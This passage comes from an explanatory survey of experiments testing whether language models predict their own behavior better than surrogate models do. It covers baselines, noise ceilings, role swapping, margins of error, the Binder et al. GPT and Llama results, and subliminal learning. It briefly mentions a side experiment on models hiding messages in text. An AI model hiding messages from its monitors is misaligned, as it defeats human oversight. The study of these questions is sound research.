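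Zeng and colleagues subtract a baseline of this kind from every score and call the remainder *skill*. In their example, a model's answer changes on only 5% of prompt edits. It would be right 95% of the time if it always forecast "no change", but its skill would be zero. A model whose answers change half the time could score only 75% and have a skill of 25 points.

Subtracting the baseline lets researchers compare targets, but it doesn't change a self-prediction advantage. Both predictors have the same target and baseline, so the baseline cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Researchers still need to check the baseline, because if both predictors score below it, the higher-scoring one may simply guess the most common answer more often.

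The baseline is hard to beat on a new task because calculating it requires the target's responses on that task, which neither predictor has seen. For example, a surrogate trained on countries and colors hasn't seen which second letter is most common among the target's animals. It could have some ability to forecast the target's responses and still score below a baseline that always guesses that letter.

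Karvonen and colleagues balanced their training data between edits that changed the behavior and edits that did not, so neither predictor could learn to succeed by always giving the same answer.

### Noise ceilings

The *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach, given randomness in the target's responses and in their measurement. For a single response at temperature 1, the best forecast is the most probable answer, so the ceiling is the average probability of that answer across prompts. If that probability is 60% on half the prompts and 90% on the rest, the ceiling is 75%, and a score of 72% is close to the best possible.

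Noise also shrinks the difference between predictors. If chance flips the recorded answer for a yes-or-no property on 10% of items, a predictor that would score 80% against clean answers scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and one that would score 70% scores 66%. The gap falls from ten points to eight. If chance flipped 30% of the answers, the gap would be only four points, and researchers could easily miss a real advantage.

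For forecasts of rates, the score is usually a correlation. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by simulation. They take the measured rate in each situation and the number of samples behind it, and simulate measuring it again twice, as if tossing a coin with that bias. They do this 300 times and calculate how well the paired measurements correlate across situations. The average correlation is the reliability, *ρ*. If the noise is unrelated to the true rates, even a forecaster who knew those rates exactly would reach a correlation of only

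$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

with a single set of measurements. A reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8, so a forecast that correlates at 0.4 has reached half of what is possible.

Blandfort and Pawar drop any combination of model and evaluation whose reliability is below 0.5. The rule uses only the target's behavior, so it can't favor one way of forecasting over another. Their ceilings are probably a little too high, because the simulation treats noise in the measured rates as real variation. The error would be largest where they had few samples, such as the eight runs per task in their customer-service evaluation.

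### When the target becomes easier to predict

Finetuning can make a model's responses more uniform. If the target starts answering "cat" to nearly every list of animals, its forecasts of its own answers will improve even without any gain in self-knowledge. One warning sign is a rise in the most-common-answer baseline after training.

*Entropy* measures how varied a set of answers is. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers are of type *i*, the entropy in bits is

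$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all answers are the same and highest when all possible answers are equally common. Suppose that before training, the second character of the target's response is "a" on 60% of test prompts and "e" on 40%, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. After training, the split is 80 to 20, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits.

Binder and colleagues correct for such a change by removing test items until the entropy matches again. If the example has 1,000 items, the trained target answers "a" on 800 and "e" on 200. Removing 500 of the "a" items at random leaves 300 and 200, which restores the original split. The accuracy of a predictor that always predicts "a" drops from 80% to 60%, while a predictor that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt keeps most of its accuracy.

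Binder and colleagues report that their results hold after this correction, but they present corrected scores only for a follow-up experiment, in which they finetuned a self-predictor again to change its behavior, and not for the comparison with surrogates. The concern is smaller for that comparison, because a target that has become more uniform is also easier for the surrogate to predict.

Entropy matching can also miss a target that has become predictable in another way. A model that always repeated the last item of a list would give answers as varied as the lists, so its entropy could stay high, yet anyone who spotted the rule could forecast every answer. Binder and colleagues respond that a capable surrogate would also learn such a rule, which should erase the target's advantage. This is convincing for simple rules, but a rule that happens to be easy for the target and hard for the surrogate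 would still give the target an advantage.

### Swapping the roles

A single comparison can't distinguish a target that knows itself from one that is simply the better forecaster. Take two invented models, each of which forecasts itself and the other:

| | Forecasting A | Forecasting B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 52% |
| Model B | 55% | 50% |

The self-prediction advantage is 60 − 55 = +5 points when A is the target. It is 50 − 52 = −2 points when B is the target, because A predicts B better than B predicts itself. The average is +1.5 points.

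Suppose that A is better at forecasting than B by *s* points whichever model is the target, and that forecasting oneself adds *d* points. Then

$$s + d = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -s + d = -2$$

which gives *d* = 1.5 and *s* = 3.5. Most of A's five-point lead is therefore general skill. Researchers who had tested only A would have reported an advantage more than three times as large as the part that comes from forecasting oneself.

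The comparison has to keep the target the same and change the predictor, because one model may be easier to forecast than another. A is 60% accurate when forecasting itself and 52% accurate when forecasting B. B is also more accurate on A (55%) than on itself (50%), so A seems to be the easier model to forecast. A's higher score on itself therefore doesn't show that it has an advantage in predicting itself.

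Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They trained Llama and Qwen models to forecast how often an edit to a prompt would change an answer, and the stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama itself. When they paired Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on the same task, they did find an advantage for self-prediction. A researcher who tested only one pair could have reached either conclusion, depending on the pair.

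Binder and colleagues look for a positive advantage in both directions. If a model gained nothing from forecasting itself, the two advantages would be *s* and −*s*, so they could not both be positive. Requiring both to be positive is stricter than requiring a positive average, and the invented models fail the stricter test.

The calculation assumes that the difference in skill is the same for both targets. If each model learns behavior like its own more easily, *d* includes that effect, and the calculation can't separate it from privileged access. The value of *d* may also differ between the models, in which case 1.5 is an average. For example, the table would be the same if A gained three points from forecasting itself, B gained none, and their skill differed by two points.

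Two models can't settle this, because they give only four scores for four unknowns: the general level of accuracy, the difference in skill, the difference in how easy the targets are, and *d*. Three models give nine scores for six unknowns, and the three extra scores help check whether the assumptions fit. Binder and colleagues had four models but didn't fill in the whole grid, because they could afford to finetune GPT-4 on only some of the others.

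### How many test items are enough

Suppose that each predictor answers 1,500 items and gets about 75% right. If the two sets of items are separate, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{1500}} \approx 0.031$$

or about three points either way. An observed advantage of two points would be compatible with no advantage at all, and also with one of five points. To bring the margin down to one point, each predictor would need about 14,400 items.

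Giving both predictors the same items and comparing them item by item is far cheaper. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Only those that one predictor gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If a share *b* of the items goes to the self-predictor alone and a share *c* to the surrogate alone, the advantage is *b* − *c* and the margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

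For 1,500 items and two predictors with nearly equal scores, this gives:

| Items that only one predictor gets right | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 37.5% | 3.1 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points |
| 10% | 1.6 points |

The top row shows the result expected if the predictors' successes were unrelated, in which case pairing doesn't shrink the margin. In practice, some items are easy for every predictor and others are hard for every predictor, so they tend to succeed on the same items and pairing does shrink the margin.

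Karvonen and colleagues found no self-prediction advantage in tests on 1,497 items with Qwen as the target and 1,392 with Llama. Another comparison in their experiment shows how precise a paired test of this size can be. On the Qwen items, they compared the trained Qwen model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the probability of ranking a true claim above a false one. The difference was −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to +0.020. They could therefore rule out a large self-prediction advantage with this many items, but could easily have missed one of 0.01 or 0.02.

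The margin of error for the average over both directions is calculated the same way. For the invented models A and B, with 1,500 separate items per score, the average is 1.5 points and its margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the data would not be enough to conclude that a model has any advantage in forecasting itself.

These formulas assume that items are independent, so they often make the margin too small. If researchers ask for both the first and second characters of one response, an unexpected response spoils both forecasts. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues drew up to four claims from each behavior they investigated. In such cases, it is safer to calculate the margin by resampling whole prompts or investigations instead of single items.

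Adding test items also doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. Finetuning the same model twice on the same data can give slightly different predictors, so testing one pair of predictors can't show how much the result would change if they were trained again. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this in a side experiment on hiding messages in text, where they dismiss a one-point gain as insignificant partly because finetuning runs differ. The same caution should apply to their smallest self-prediction advantage, 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, even though it is statistically significant. Repeating the training several times would show how large such differences are, but it would take several times as much compute.

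When a test shows no advantage, the upper end of the interval is more informative than the lack of significance. Before scoring their test set, Blandfort and Pawar decided that a difference in correlation of less than 0.05 would be too small to matter. If the whole interval lay within 0.05 of zero, they would call the two methods equivalent. If only its upper end was below 0.05, they would say the advantage was small at most. If the interval included zero but reached 0.05 or more, they would report finding no advantage but being unable to rule one out.

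## The first full test on GPT and Llama models

Binder and colleagues released their results in October 2024 and presented them at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. Newer models have replaced all four, but researchers still compare later findings with these results.

### Accuracy on new tasks

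Before any training, GPT-4o forecast its own responses on the held-out tasks with 32.6% accuracy, Llama with 26.4% and GPT-3.5 with 16.3%. Training on records of their own behavior raised these scores to 49.4%, 48.5% and 37.3%.

The averages mix questions with two possible answers and questions with dozens. Binder and colleagues mark the most-common-answer baselines on their charts but don't give the values. They report that before training, only GPT-4o scored above its baseline, and only slightly. After training, GPT-4o beat the baseline on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of a response.

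Their headline comparison is between Llama and GPT-4o. Llama forecast itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained to forecast Llama, reached 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o forecast itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama forecast it with 36.6%. The average self-prediction advantage is

$$\frac{(48.5 - 31.8) + (49.4 - 36.6)}{2} = \frac{16.7 + 12.8}{2} = 14.75 \text{ points}$$

Llama is the better forecaster in general by only about two points, using the same calculation as for the invented models A and B, although GPT-4o was stronger on most other tasks. General forecasting skill therefore explains very little of the gap.

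Binder and colleagues also checked every model's forecasts against every other model's responses. These are the accuracies for the trained predictors, rounded to whole percentages, with a dash for pairs they didn't train:

| Target | Forecast by itself | By GPT-4o | By Llama 70B | By GPT-4 | By GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | | 37% | 42% | 32% |
| Llama 70B | 49% | 32% | | – | 30% |
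| GPT-4 | 52% | 38% | – | | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 37% | 34% | – | |

Every target predicted its own behavior better than any surrogate did. GPT-4 came closest to matching GPT-4o, trailing it by eight points, possibly because the two models come from the same company and resemble each other. The figures in the GPT-4 row are about three points higher than the paper's figures for the same predictors elsewhere, but the gap between the predictors is the same.

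GPT-3.5 barely fits the pattern, with an advantage of only 0.8 points (p = 0.002). On new prompts from the training tasks, stronger models forecast GPT-3.5 better than it forecast itself. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 was too weak to work out properties such as the second character. The average advantage for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o together is about nine points, but nearly all of it comes from forecasts of GPT-4o.

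### The surrogates forecast themselves better than their targets

The same set of comparisons shows how well each surrogate's forecasts matched its own responses, which it had never trained to forecast:

| Surrogate | Trained to forecast | Matches the target | Matches itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 32% | 42% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 42% | 53% |

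The predictions of all nine surrogates matched their own behavior better than their targets' behavior. GPT-4 predicted its own behavior about as well after training on GPT-4o's responses (53%) as after training on its own (52%). Much of what the models learned in training must therefore have been how to answer this kind of question, rather than facts about a particular model.

This supports the idea that a model has an advantage in predicting its own behavior, since these surrogates forecast themselves well without any records of how they behave. But it also suggests that the surrogates are poor outside observers. After about 30,000 examples of Llama's behavior, GPT-4o's forecasts still matched GPT-4o's behavior better than Llama's. A predictor less influenced by its own behavior might have learned more from the same records, in which case the 16.7-point gap overstates how much information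 the records lack.

The results also depend on whether the predictors have to forecast the target as it was before or after self-prediction training. Binder and colleagues describe the change in behavior from this training as slight, and it made no difference to the scores for Llama, but it made a large difference for GPT-4. The trained GPT-4 correctly predicted 52% of its own new responses but only 39% of the original GPT-4's, while GPT-4o predicted 38% of the new responses and 35% of the original ones. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-4o is therefore 14 points on the new responses and four on the original ones.

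The four-point figure may not be the fairer one. GPT-4 had trained on the original responses, so if it had simply learned from those records, it should have predicted them better than the new ones. It predicted the new ones better, which suggests that its forecasts matched its current behavior. The new responses might also have been easier to predict, but GPT-4o had trained on them and still gained only three points.

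### Strong and weak properties

The improvement from training varied a lot between properties. These are the self-prediction accuracies on held-out tasks, before and after training:

| Property | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% → 63.2% | 28.4% → 67.3% | 3.5% → 45.6% |
| Third word | 7.4% → 8.8% | 1.6% → 6.2% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| Second character | 19.0% → 49.8% | 19.1% → 47.6% | 16.0% → 32.3% |
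| Even or odd | 40.4% → 60.7% | 57.7% → 63.2% | 60.4% → 45.9% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% → 74.4% | 51.2% → 64.0% | 42.0% → 73.9% |
| Fits a description, such as "wealth-seeking" | 78.0% → 86.8% | 60.4% → 72.7% | 38.7% → 62.1% |
| Among listed options | 77.5% → 92.3% | 84.6% → 89.3% | 71.1% → 86.6% |

The highest scores are not necessarily the most impressive. The last four properties have only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-3.5 scored below that on even and odd numbers. A score of about 50% on second characters shows more skill, because many letters are possible.

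Accuracy fell quickly further into the response. Llama predicted the first character correctly 63.7% of the time, the second 47.7% and the third 30.0%. Accuracy on words fell more steeply, from 67.3% for the first to 12.2% for the second and 6.1% for the third. A self-prediction advantage can hardly show up on third words, because no model could reliably predict its own.

Binder and colleagues report that the advantage over surrogates holds across most datasets and properties for every target except GPT-3.5. They plot the advantage for four properties (first word, second character, fit to a description and choice among options) but give no values, so the size of each advantage is uncertain. It would help to know how much of the average comes from first words, since a model can get many of those right by answering the quoted prompt as it normally would.

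The skill also transferred poorly to other kinds of self-knowledge. The researchers tested their trained GPT-4o on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. It scored 0.48 overall, compared with 0.47 for the untrained model and 0.49 for a control model trained on similar tasks that didn't involve forecasting itself. On the one test of predicting its own next token, the trained model scored 0.41, while the untrained model and the control both scored 0.26. Training didn't help GPT-4o forecast whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", or forecast properties that depend on a long response.

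### Forecasting how likely each answer is

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose the target, asked to name an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. "Cat" and "bat" both have "a" as their second character, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would answer "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%.

The predictors' training data contained no direct information about these percentages, because the researchers had collected the target's responses at temperature 0 and each example showed only its top answer. The example above would have the desired reply "a" whether the target produces an "a" 70% of the time or 99%. If a self-predictor can tell these cases apart on new prompts, it probably got that information from somewhere other than the training examples.

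To test this, Binder and colleagues took 1,000 held-out prompts, sampled the responses and the forecasts 20 times each at temperature 1, and calculated an error score:

1. For each prompt, they worked out how often the target's responses had each value of the property, such as "a" as the second character.
2. They sorted these values into bins by how often they occurred.
3. In each bin, they compared the average frequency with the average probability in the forecasts.
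4. They averaged the absolute differences across bins.

If the characters in one bin occur 70% of the time on average and the forecasts give them 55%, that bin contributes an error of 15 points. For Llama, the error on the second character of an animal's name was 23.0 without training, 21.3 with cross-training and 8.7 with self-prediction training.

The results for the other properties were less consistent:

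| Target and property | Untrained | Cross-trained | Self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o, fit to a description | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, among options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama, first word | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama, second character | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama, fit to a description | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
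| Llama, among options | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

GPT-4o's self-predictor had the lowest error on all four properties. Llama's self-predictor had a clear lead on first words and second characters, but it barely beat the untrained model on listed options and did worse than both alternatives at predicting whether a choice fits a description. The last two properties are the closest to what people would want to ask a model about its values.

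Some of the calibration gap probably reflects the accuracy gap, because a predictor that often predicts the wrong answer will also have a high error score. For example, a surrogate that predicts "e" where the target nearly always produces "a" will give "a" too low a probability.

A predictor can also become somewhat calibrated just by being uncertain. If it can't predict whether "a" or "e" will be more common, it will split its forecast between them, and the target's outputs are often split on the same prompts. This could have helped the cross-trained models too, but their error on second characters was only slightly lower than the untrained model's when Llama was the target, and higher when GPT-4o was. The self-predictors seem to have been better at predicting which prompts would split the target's outputs.

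Binder and colleagues also point out that self-predictors were well calibrated for the target's second and third most likely answers. On second characters, GPT-4o's calibration error was 4.5 for the second answer and 3.8 for the third, compared with 22.1 for the top answer, which is not especially good. But there is less room for error on the second and third answers, because their probabilities cannot exceed one half and one third, respectively.

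### Objections and replies

After the paper's release, readers debated it online with several of the researchers. Some thought it was obvious that a model would predict its own output better than a different model does. One compared the result to fitting both a linear and a logistic regression to each half of a dataset. The two linear models would probably agree with each other most, but nobody would take that as evidence that linear regression is introspective.

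The researchers answered that untrained models often show no such advantage. Before training, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted its own responses only 16% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-3.5's responses correctly 22% of the time and GPT-4o did so 29% of the time. The advantage therefore isn't automatic, though GPT-3.5's score may be low partly because untrained models refused so many of the questions. These results don't rebut the regression analogy, which is about why trained models have an advantage.

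A more specific version of the objection was that training had taught the models to ignore the hypothetical. Given the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and a question about the second letter of its response, a model could treat the question as "What is the second letter of the next country?" It would then work out the country and take its second letter, much as a model can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". Each model would do best on its own behavior because it would come up with the same country whether it was continuing the list or answering the question about its response.

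The researchers largely accepted this description but disagreed about what it implies. They agreed that the words "if you were asked" might not matter, and the mechanism they proposed, self-simulation, is similar. But while any capable model can work out who the president's mother was from facts in its training data, no such facts determine which country Llama would name next. GPT-4o couldn't forecast Llama's choice well even after training on Llama's behavior.

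The objection fits the surrogates' results well. A model that treats the question as an ordinary one about the next country will forecast its own answer, whichever model is the target, and all nine surrogates tended to do so. So the disagreement is mostly about whether to call this introspection. It meets Binder and colleagues' definition, but the critics wanted evidence of something more like a self-model. One critic suggested asking whether a model would review a violent film favorably, which it could answer from knowing its own tastes without composing the review. The researchers replied that another model with the same behavioral data could learn such a taste too, so success might not show privileged access.

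Another critic thought that 49% was suspiciously low, arguing that a model with real access to itself should learn during training that the correct answer always follows from its own response, and so score close to 100%. The researchers replied that the model has to produce the response internally and extract a property from it before writing anything. Accuracy was much higher when models only had to reproduce their responses. GPT-3.5 could do that fairly well and failed mainly at extracting the property. The researchers added that OpenAI's models vary even at temperature 0, which limits the best possible score. The critic asked them to show that limit on their charts, but the conference version still doesn't include it.

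Some readers took the need for training as evidence against introspection, since a model with access to itself should not need thousands of examples to use that access. The researchers thought training brought out an ability the models already had. The surrogates' scores partly support this view, because models became better at forecasting themselves even when they trained on another model's answers. But practice with the format and fewer refusals would also raise those scores.

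A reader asked whether addressing the surrogate as "you" had put it at a disadvantage, and the researchers admitted that they hadn't tested this. They then added the test to the conference version. Changing the wording to "another model" raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than a point.

The definition also drew the objection that anyone could in principle work out every fact about a model by training it again on the same data, since the model is the product of that data. The researchers replied that retraining would also require the random numbers that set the model's initial weights, and that in practice their test uses a much more limited outsider, another language model.

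### Later tests

No one appears to have repeated the full experiment on the same kinds of task with models from 2025 or 2026. Several groups have run versions of it with a different task, different training or both.

Zeng and colleagues came closest, with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. One of their tasks, which they trace to Binder and colleagues, is to predict how often a checkable feature will appear in a model's output. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code for a programming exercise would call certain built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did. However, they compared self-trained and cross-trained models on the prompt-edit task instead, with mixed results.

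Naphade and colleagues asked newer models for specific words in their own responses, but didn't train other models on those models' behavior. Blandfort and Pawar tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, among others, on rates of behavior such as giving in to pushback. They also finetuned some models on records of their own behavior, but didn't compare them with a cross-trained model.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) tested a wide range of open models without this kind of training. It compared their answers to questions about grammar and likely next words with the probabilities they assigned when processing the text directly. After accounting for how similar the models were to one another, it found no evidence that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than another model's answers did. This is a reason to doubt that models have special access to their own probabilities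 by default, but the study didn't test whether they can gain it through training.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes from both sets of results that models predict themselves better than they predict others, because each has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, and that this doesn't require explicit awareness of their own processing. This interpretation fits the GPT and Llama results, but if it is right, a sufficiently similar surrogate might predict the target nearly as well as the target predicts itself.

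## Why a surrogate can fall short when the target has no special access

A surrogate may score below the target because it was trained on too few records, because training failed to teach it what the records contain, or because it is a different model with different tendencies. Any of these could cause a gap even if an ideal learner could forecast the target from its records alone. Binder and colleagues tested whether more records would help. Evidence on the other explanations comes mostly from experiments that did not study self-prediction.

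### More records of the same kind

Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to forecast Llama on sets of 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Its accuracy leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, well below the 48.5% that Llama reached in forecasting itself. With GPT-4 as the target, GPT-4o leveled off at about 36.2% with 20,000 examples, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 forecasting itself. The 35.2% figure doesn't match GPT-4o's score on Llama in the headline comparison, which is about three points lower, so Llama's advantage is 13 points by one figure and 17 by the other.

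The plateau shows that GPT-4o had little to gain from further examples of the same kind, but different examples might still have helped. All the training examples came from six tasks, none of which were in the test. Records of how Llama continues lists of countries might teach a surrogate that Llama favors well-known items, but they contain hardly any information about which animal Llama associates with cows. A surrogate could learn Llama's general habits from the first 10,000 examples and learn nothing new from the rest.

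The 30,000 examples must also describe only about 6,000 different responses, with several questions about each, because Binder and colleagues took up to 1,000 prompts from each of the six tasks. Each example contained only a property of the response, such as the "e" in "bear". A surrogate that saw whole responses, or the target's probabilities for several possible responses, could learn more from each prompt.

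Unfamiliar tasks don't seem to be the whole explanation. Every target except GPT-3.5 kept its advantage over the surrogates on new prompts from the six training tasks, for which the surrogates had seen directly relevant records. But even 1,000 lists of countries is a small sample of how a model associates about 200 countries with one another.

A learning curve can also flatten because the training procedure can't extract more from the data. For the OpenAI models, Binder and colleagues reused a learning rate from earlier runs without tuning it for this task. The plateau therefore estimates how accurate this surrogate could become with this training procedure and unlimited records of this kind, but the best possible accuracy from the records, *A*\*, could be higher.

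A better control would vary the kind of records as well as their number, and would tune the surrogate at each training-set size. It would also measure the self-predictor's accuracy at each size, which Binder and colleagues show only for 30,000 examples. If the self-predictor reached 48% accuracy after 1,000 examples, it would be unlikely to have learned its behavior from so few, and the training would mainly have taught it how to answer the questions.

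### Copying a network is hard even for an identical one

Training a surrogate resembles *knowledge distillation*, in which engineers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They usually want a small student that performs nearly as well as a large teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) instead studied how often the student gives the same answer as its teacher on new inputs. This measure, which they call *fidelity*, is much closer to what a surrogate needs.

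With a small network that classifies handwritten characters, distillation worked as expected, and student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of test images. Agreement was below 80% for ResNet-56, a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, even after the researchers enlarged the training set with artificially generated pictures. This student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly by arriving at the same weights.

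Stanton and colleagues considered two reasons a student might not match its teacher. The training examples might be compatible with many different students, only some of which match the teacher on other inputs. Or training might fail to make the student match the teacher even on the training examples. More varied examples raised agreement a little, which is some evidence for the first reason, but the second seemed to be the main problem. When they rotated, flipped and recolored the training images, the student agreed with its identical teacher on only about 60% of the images it was training on. In a simpler experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000.

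What did help was starting close to the teacher. The researchers set the student's starting weights to a mixture of the teacher's final weights *θ*ₜ and random weights *θ*ᵣ:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

With *λ* at 0.25 or below, the trained student still disagreed with the teacher on many images, but at 0.375 agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting close to the teacher's final weights therefore mattered. Agreement was 77% whether the student started from the teacher's initial random weights or from different ones.

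A self-predictor starts with the target's final weights, the equivalent of *λ* = 1, so it already produces the behavior and only has to learn to answer questions about it. A surrogate also has to learn the behavior, and these experiments show that a network can fail to do so even with enough capacity, plenty of data and an identical design.

The size of the failure in these experiments doesn't apply to language models. Most of the students began with random weights, whereas a surrogate begins with a great deal of knowledge that it shares with the target. But a surrogate sees only one answer per question and faces new tasks, while the students saw the teacher's probabilities for every category and were tested on familiar kinds of images.

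*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later found a similar pattern in language models. It compared students' and teachers' responses to mathematical problems and instructions, measuring overlap in wording and similarity in meaning. Distillation brought the responses closer together than ordinary finetuning did, but fidelity stayed low and was only weakly related to how well the student performed. A surrogate can therefore be capable without being faithful, so GPT-4o's general strength is weak evidence that it learned to imitate Llama.

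Scoring the surrogate on its own training examples, a check from this research, would be easy to add to a cross-prediction test. If the surrogate gets many of them wrong, its failure on new prompts is weak evidence about what the records contain. A high score is harder to interpret, because the surrogate may have memorized the answers.

Another check is to train a second copy of the surrogate on an unrelated model's records and test both copies on the target. Stanton and colleagues did the equivalent with their image classifiers. In many cases, students of a different teacher agreed with the original teacher nearly as often as its own student did, because all of the networks were good at the task and so gave many of the same answers. If GPT-4o forecast Llama as well after training on another model's records as it did after training on Llama's, it would have learned nothing specific to Llama,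 and its score would be a poor guide to what could be learned from Llama's records.

### The same records can teach similar models more

Even a surrogate that trains well may learn less from the records than a model more closely related to the target would. The clearest evidence is *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then finetuned a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favorite animal, although its training data never mentioned cats.

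The original experiments showed no such transfer between models that started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues also argued mathematically that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

If that held generally, identical records would not give two surrogates equally useful evidence. A model related to the target could pick up habits from the text that an unrelated model never would, including habits that appear only on other tasks.

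Newer results weaken the claim about starting weights but not the broader point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) gave small open models a preference for an animal and trained students on numbers those models produced. It then measured the rise in the probability that a student would name the animal. As controls, other students were trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how often a student's probability exceeded that of every control, and the median rise in those cases. The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million weights.

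| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Preferences passed between all of these pairs more often than chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary for this transfer. They don't always help either. Among the OLMo models, students that shared only the teacher's starting weights exceeded the controls no more often than students that shared neither the weights nor the training text. But the transfer was far stronger in both families when teacher and student were the same model.

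This advantage also depended on the kind of record. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of the numbers it generated, preferences spread between different models with no consistent advantage for same-model pairs. A distant surrogate might therefore match a closely related one if it were trained on output probabilities. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so it doesn't seem to depend on low-rank adaptation, despite the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

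They also looked for what in the numbers carried the preference. In the Pythia models, much of it came from how often each number appeared. Numbers drawn at random with the teacher's frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in those models, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Any model can learn that a number is slightly more common than usual, but how learning this affects its answers about animals depends on the model.

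In the experiments with output probabilities, Pythia-160M's preference transferred to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but little transferred from any of them to Pythia-160M. If model A learns easily from B's records while B learns little from A's, swapping the predictor and target roles leaves part of that imbalance in the result.

Subliminal learning experiments are limited evidence about cross-prediction. The students acquired a preference, whereas a surrogate has to forecast another model's, and most of the detailed experiments used very small models. Still, the results show that two predictors given identical records may not be able to learn the same things from them.

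### Separating self-knowledge from resemblance

Every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that this alone might make a model the best predictor of itself. They looked for an advantage in self-prediction that resemblance doesn't explain.

They compared two measures of what a model treats as good English. Take the sentences "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The direct measure is how much more probable the model makes one than the other:

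$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The stated measure comes from asking the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and recording how strongly it favors answer 1 over answer 2. The researchers averaged this over both orders of the sentences because models can favor whichever option comes first. They also used eight wordings of the question.

They then correlated the stated preferences of model A with the direct preferences of model B, for every pair among 21 open models, including each model paired with itself. If A has access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match those probabilities more closely than they match B's, even when B is nearly identical to A. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and some of the OLMo-2 models differed only in the random seed used in training.

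To measure resemblance, Song, Mahowald and Hu correlated the two models' direct preferences with each other. This requires no questions to the models, so it is independent of what they say. They could then fit a regression:

$$r(\text{stated}_A, \text{direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, r(\text{direct}_A, \text{direct}_B) + \gamma$$

Here *γ* depends on the relationship between A and B and is zero when they are the same model. If models had special access to themselves, *γ* would be negative for every pair of different models, because a model's statements would follow another model's probabilities less closely than the similarity between the two models predicts.

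Resemblance between models mattered (*β*₁ = .10), but *γ* was positive rather than negative, at +.05, both for models from the same family and for unrelated models. It was not significantly different from zero for models that differed only in their seed or only in whether they had instruction training. A model's statements therefore followed its own probabilities slightly less closely than resemblance alone would predict.

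In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. Two of the four datasets were grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, which have no right answer, so models couldn't agree with themselves or one another on these simply by all being correct. The results again showed an effect of resemblance between models, but no additional effect of comparing a model with itself. Restricting the analysis to the largest models didn't change this.

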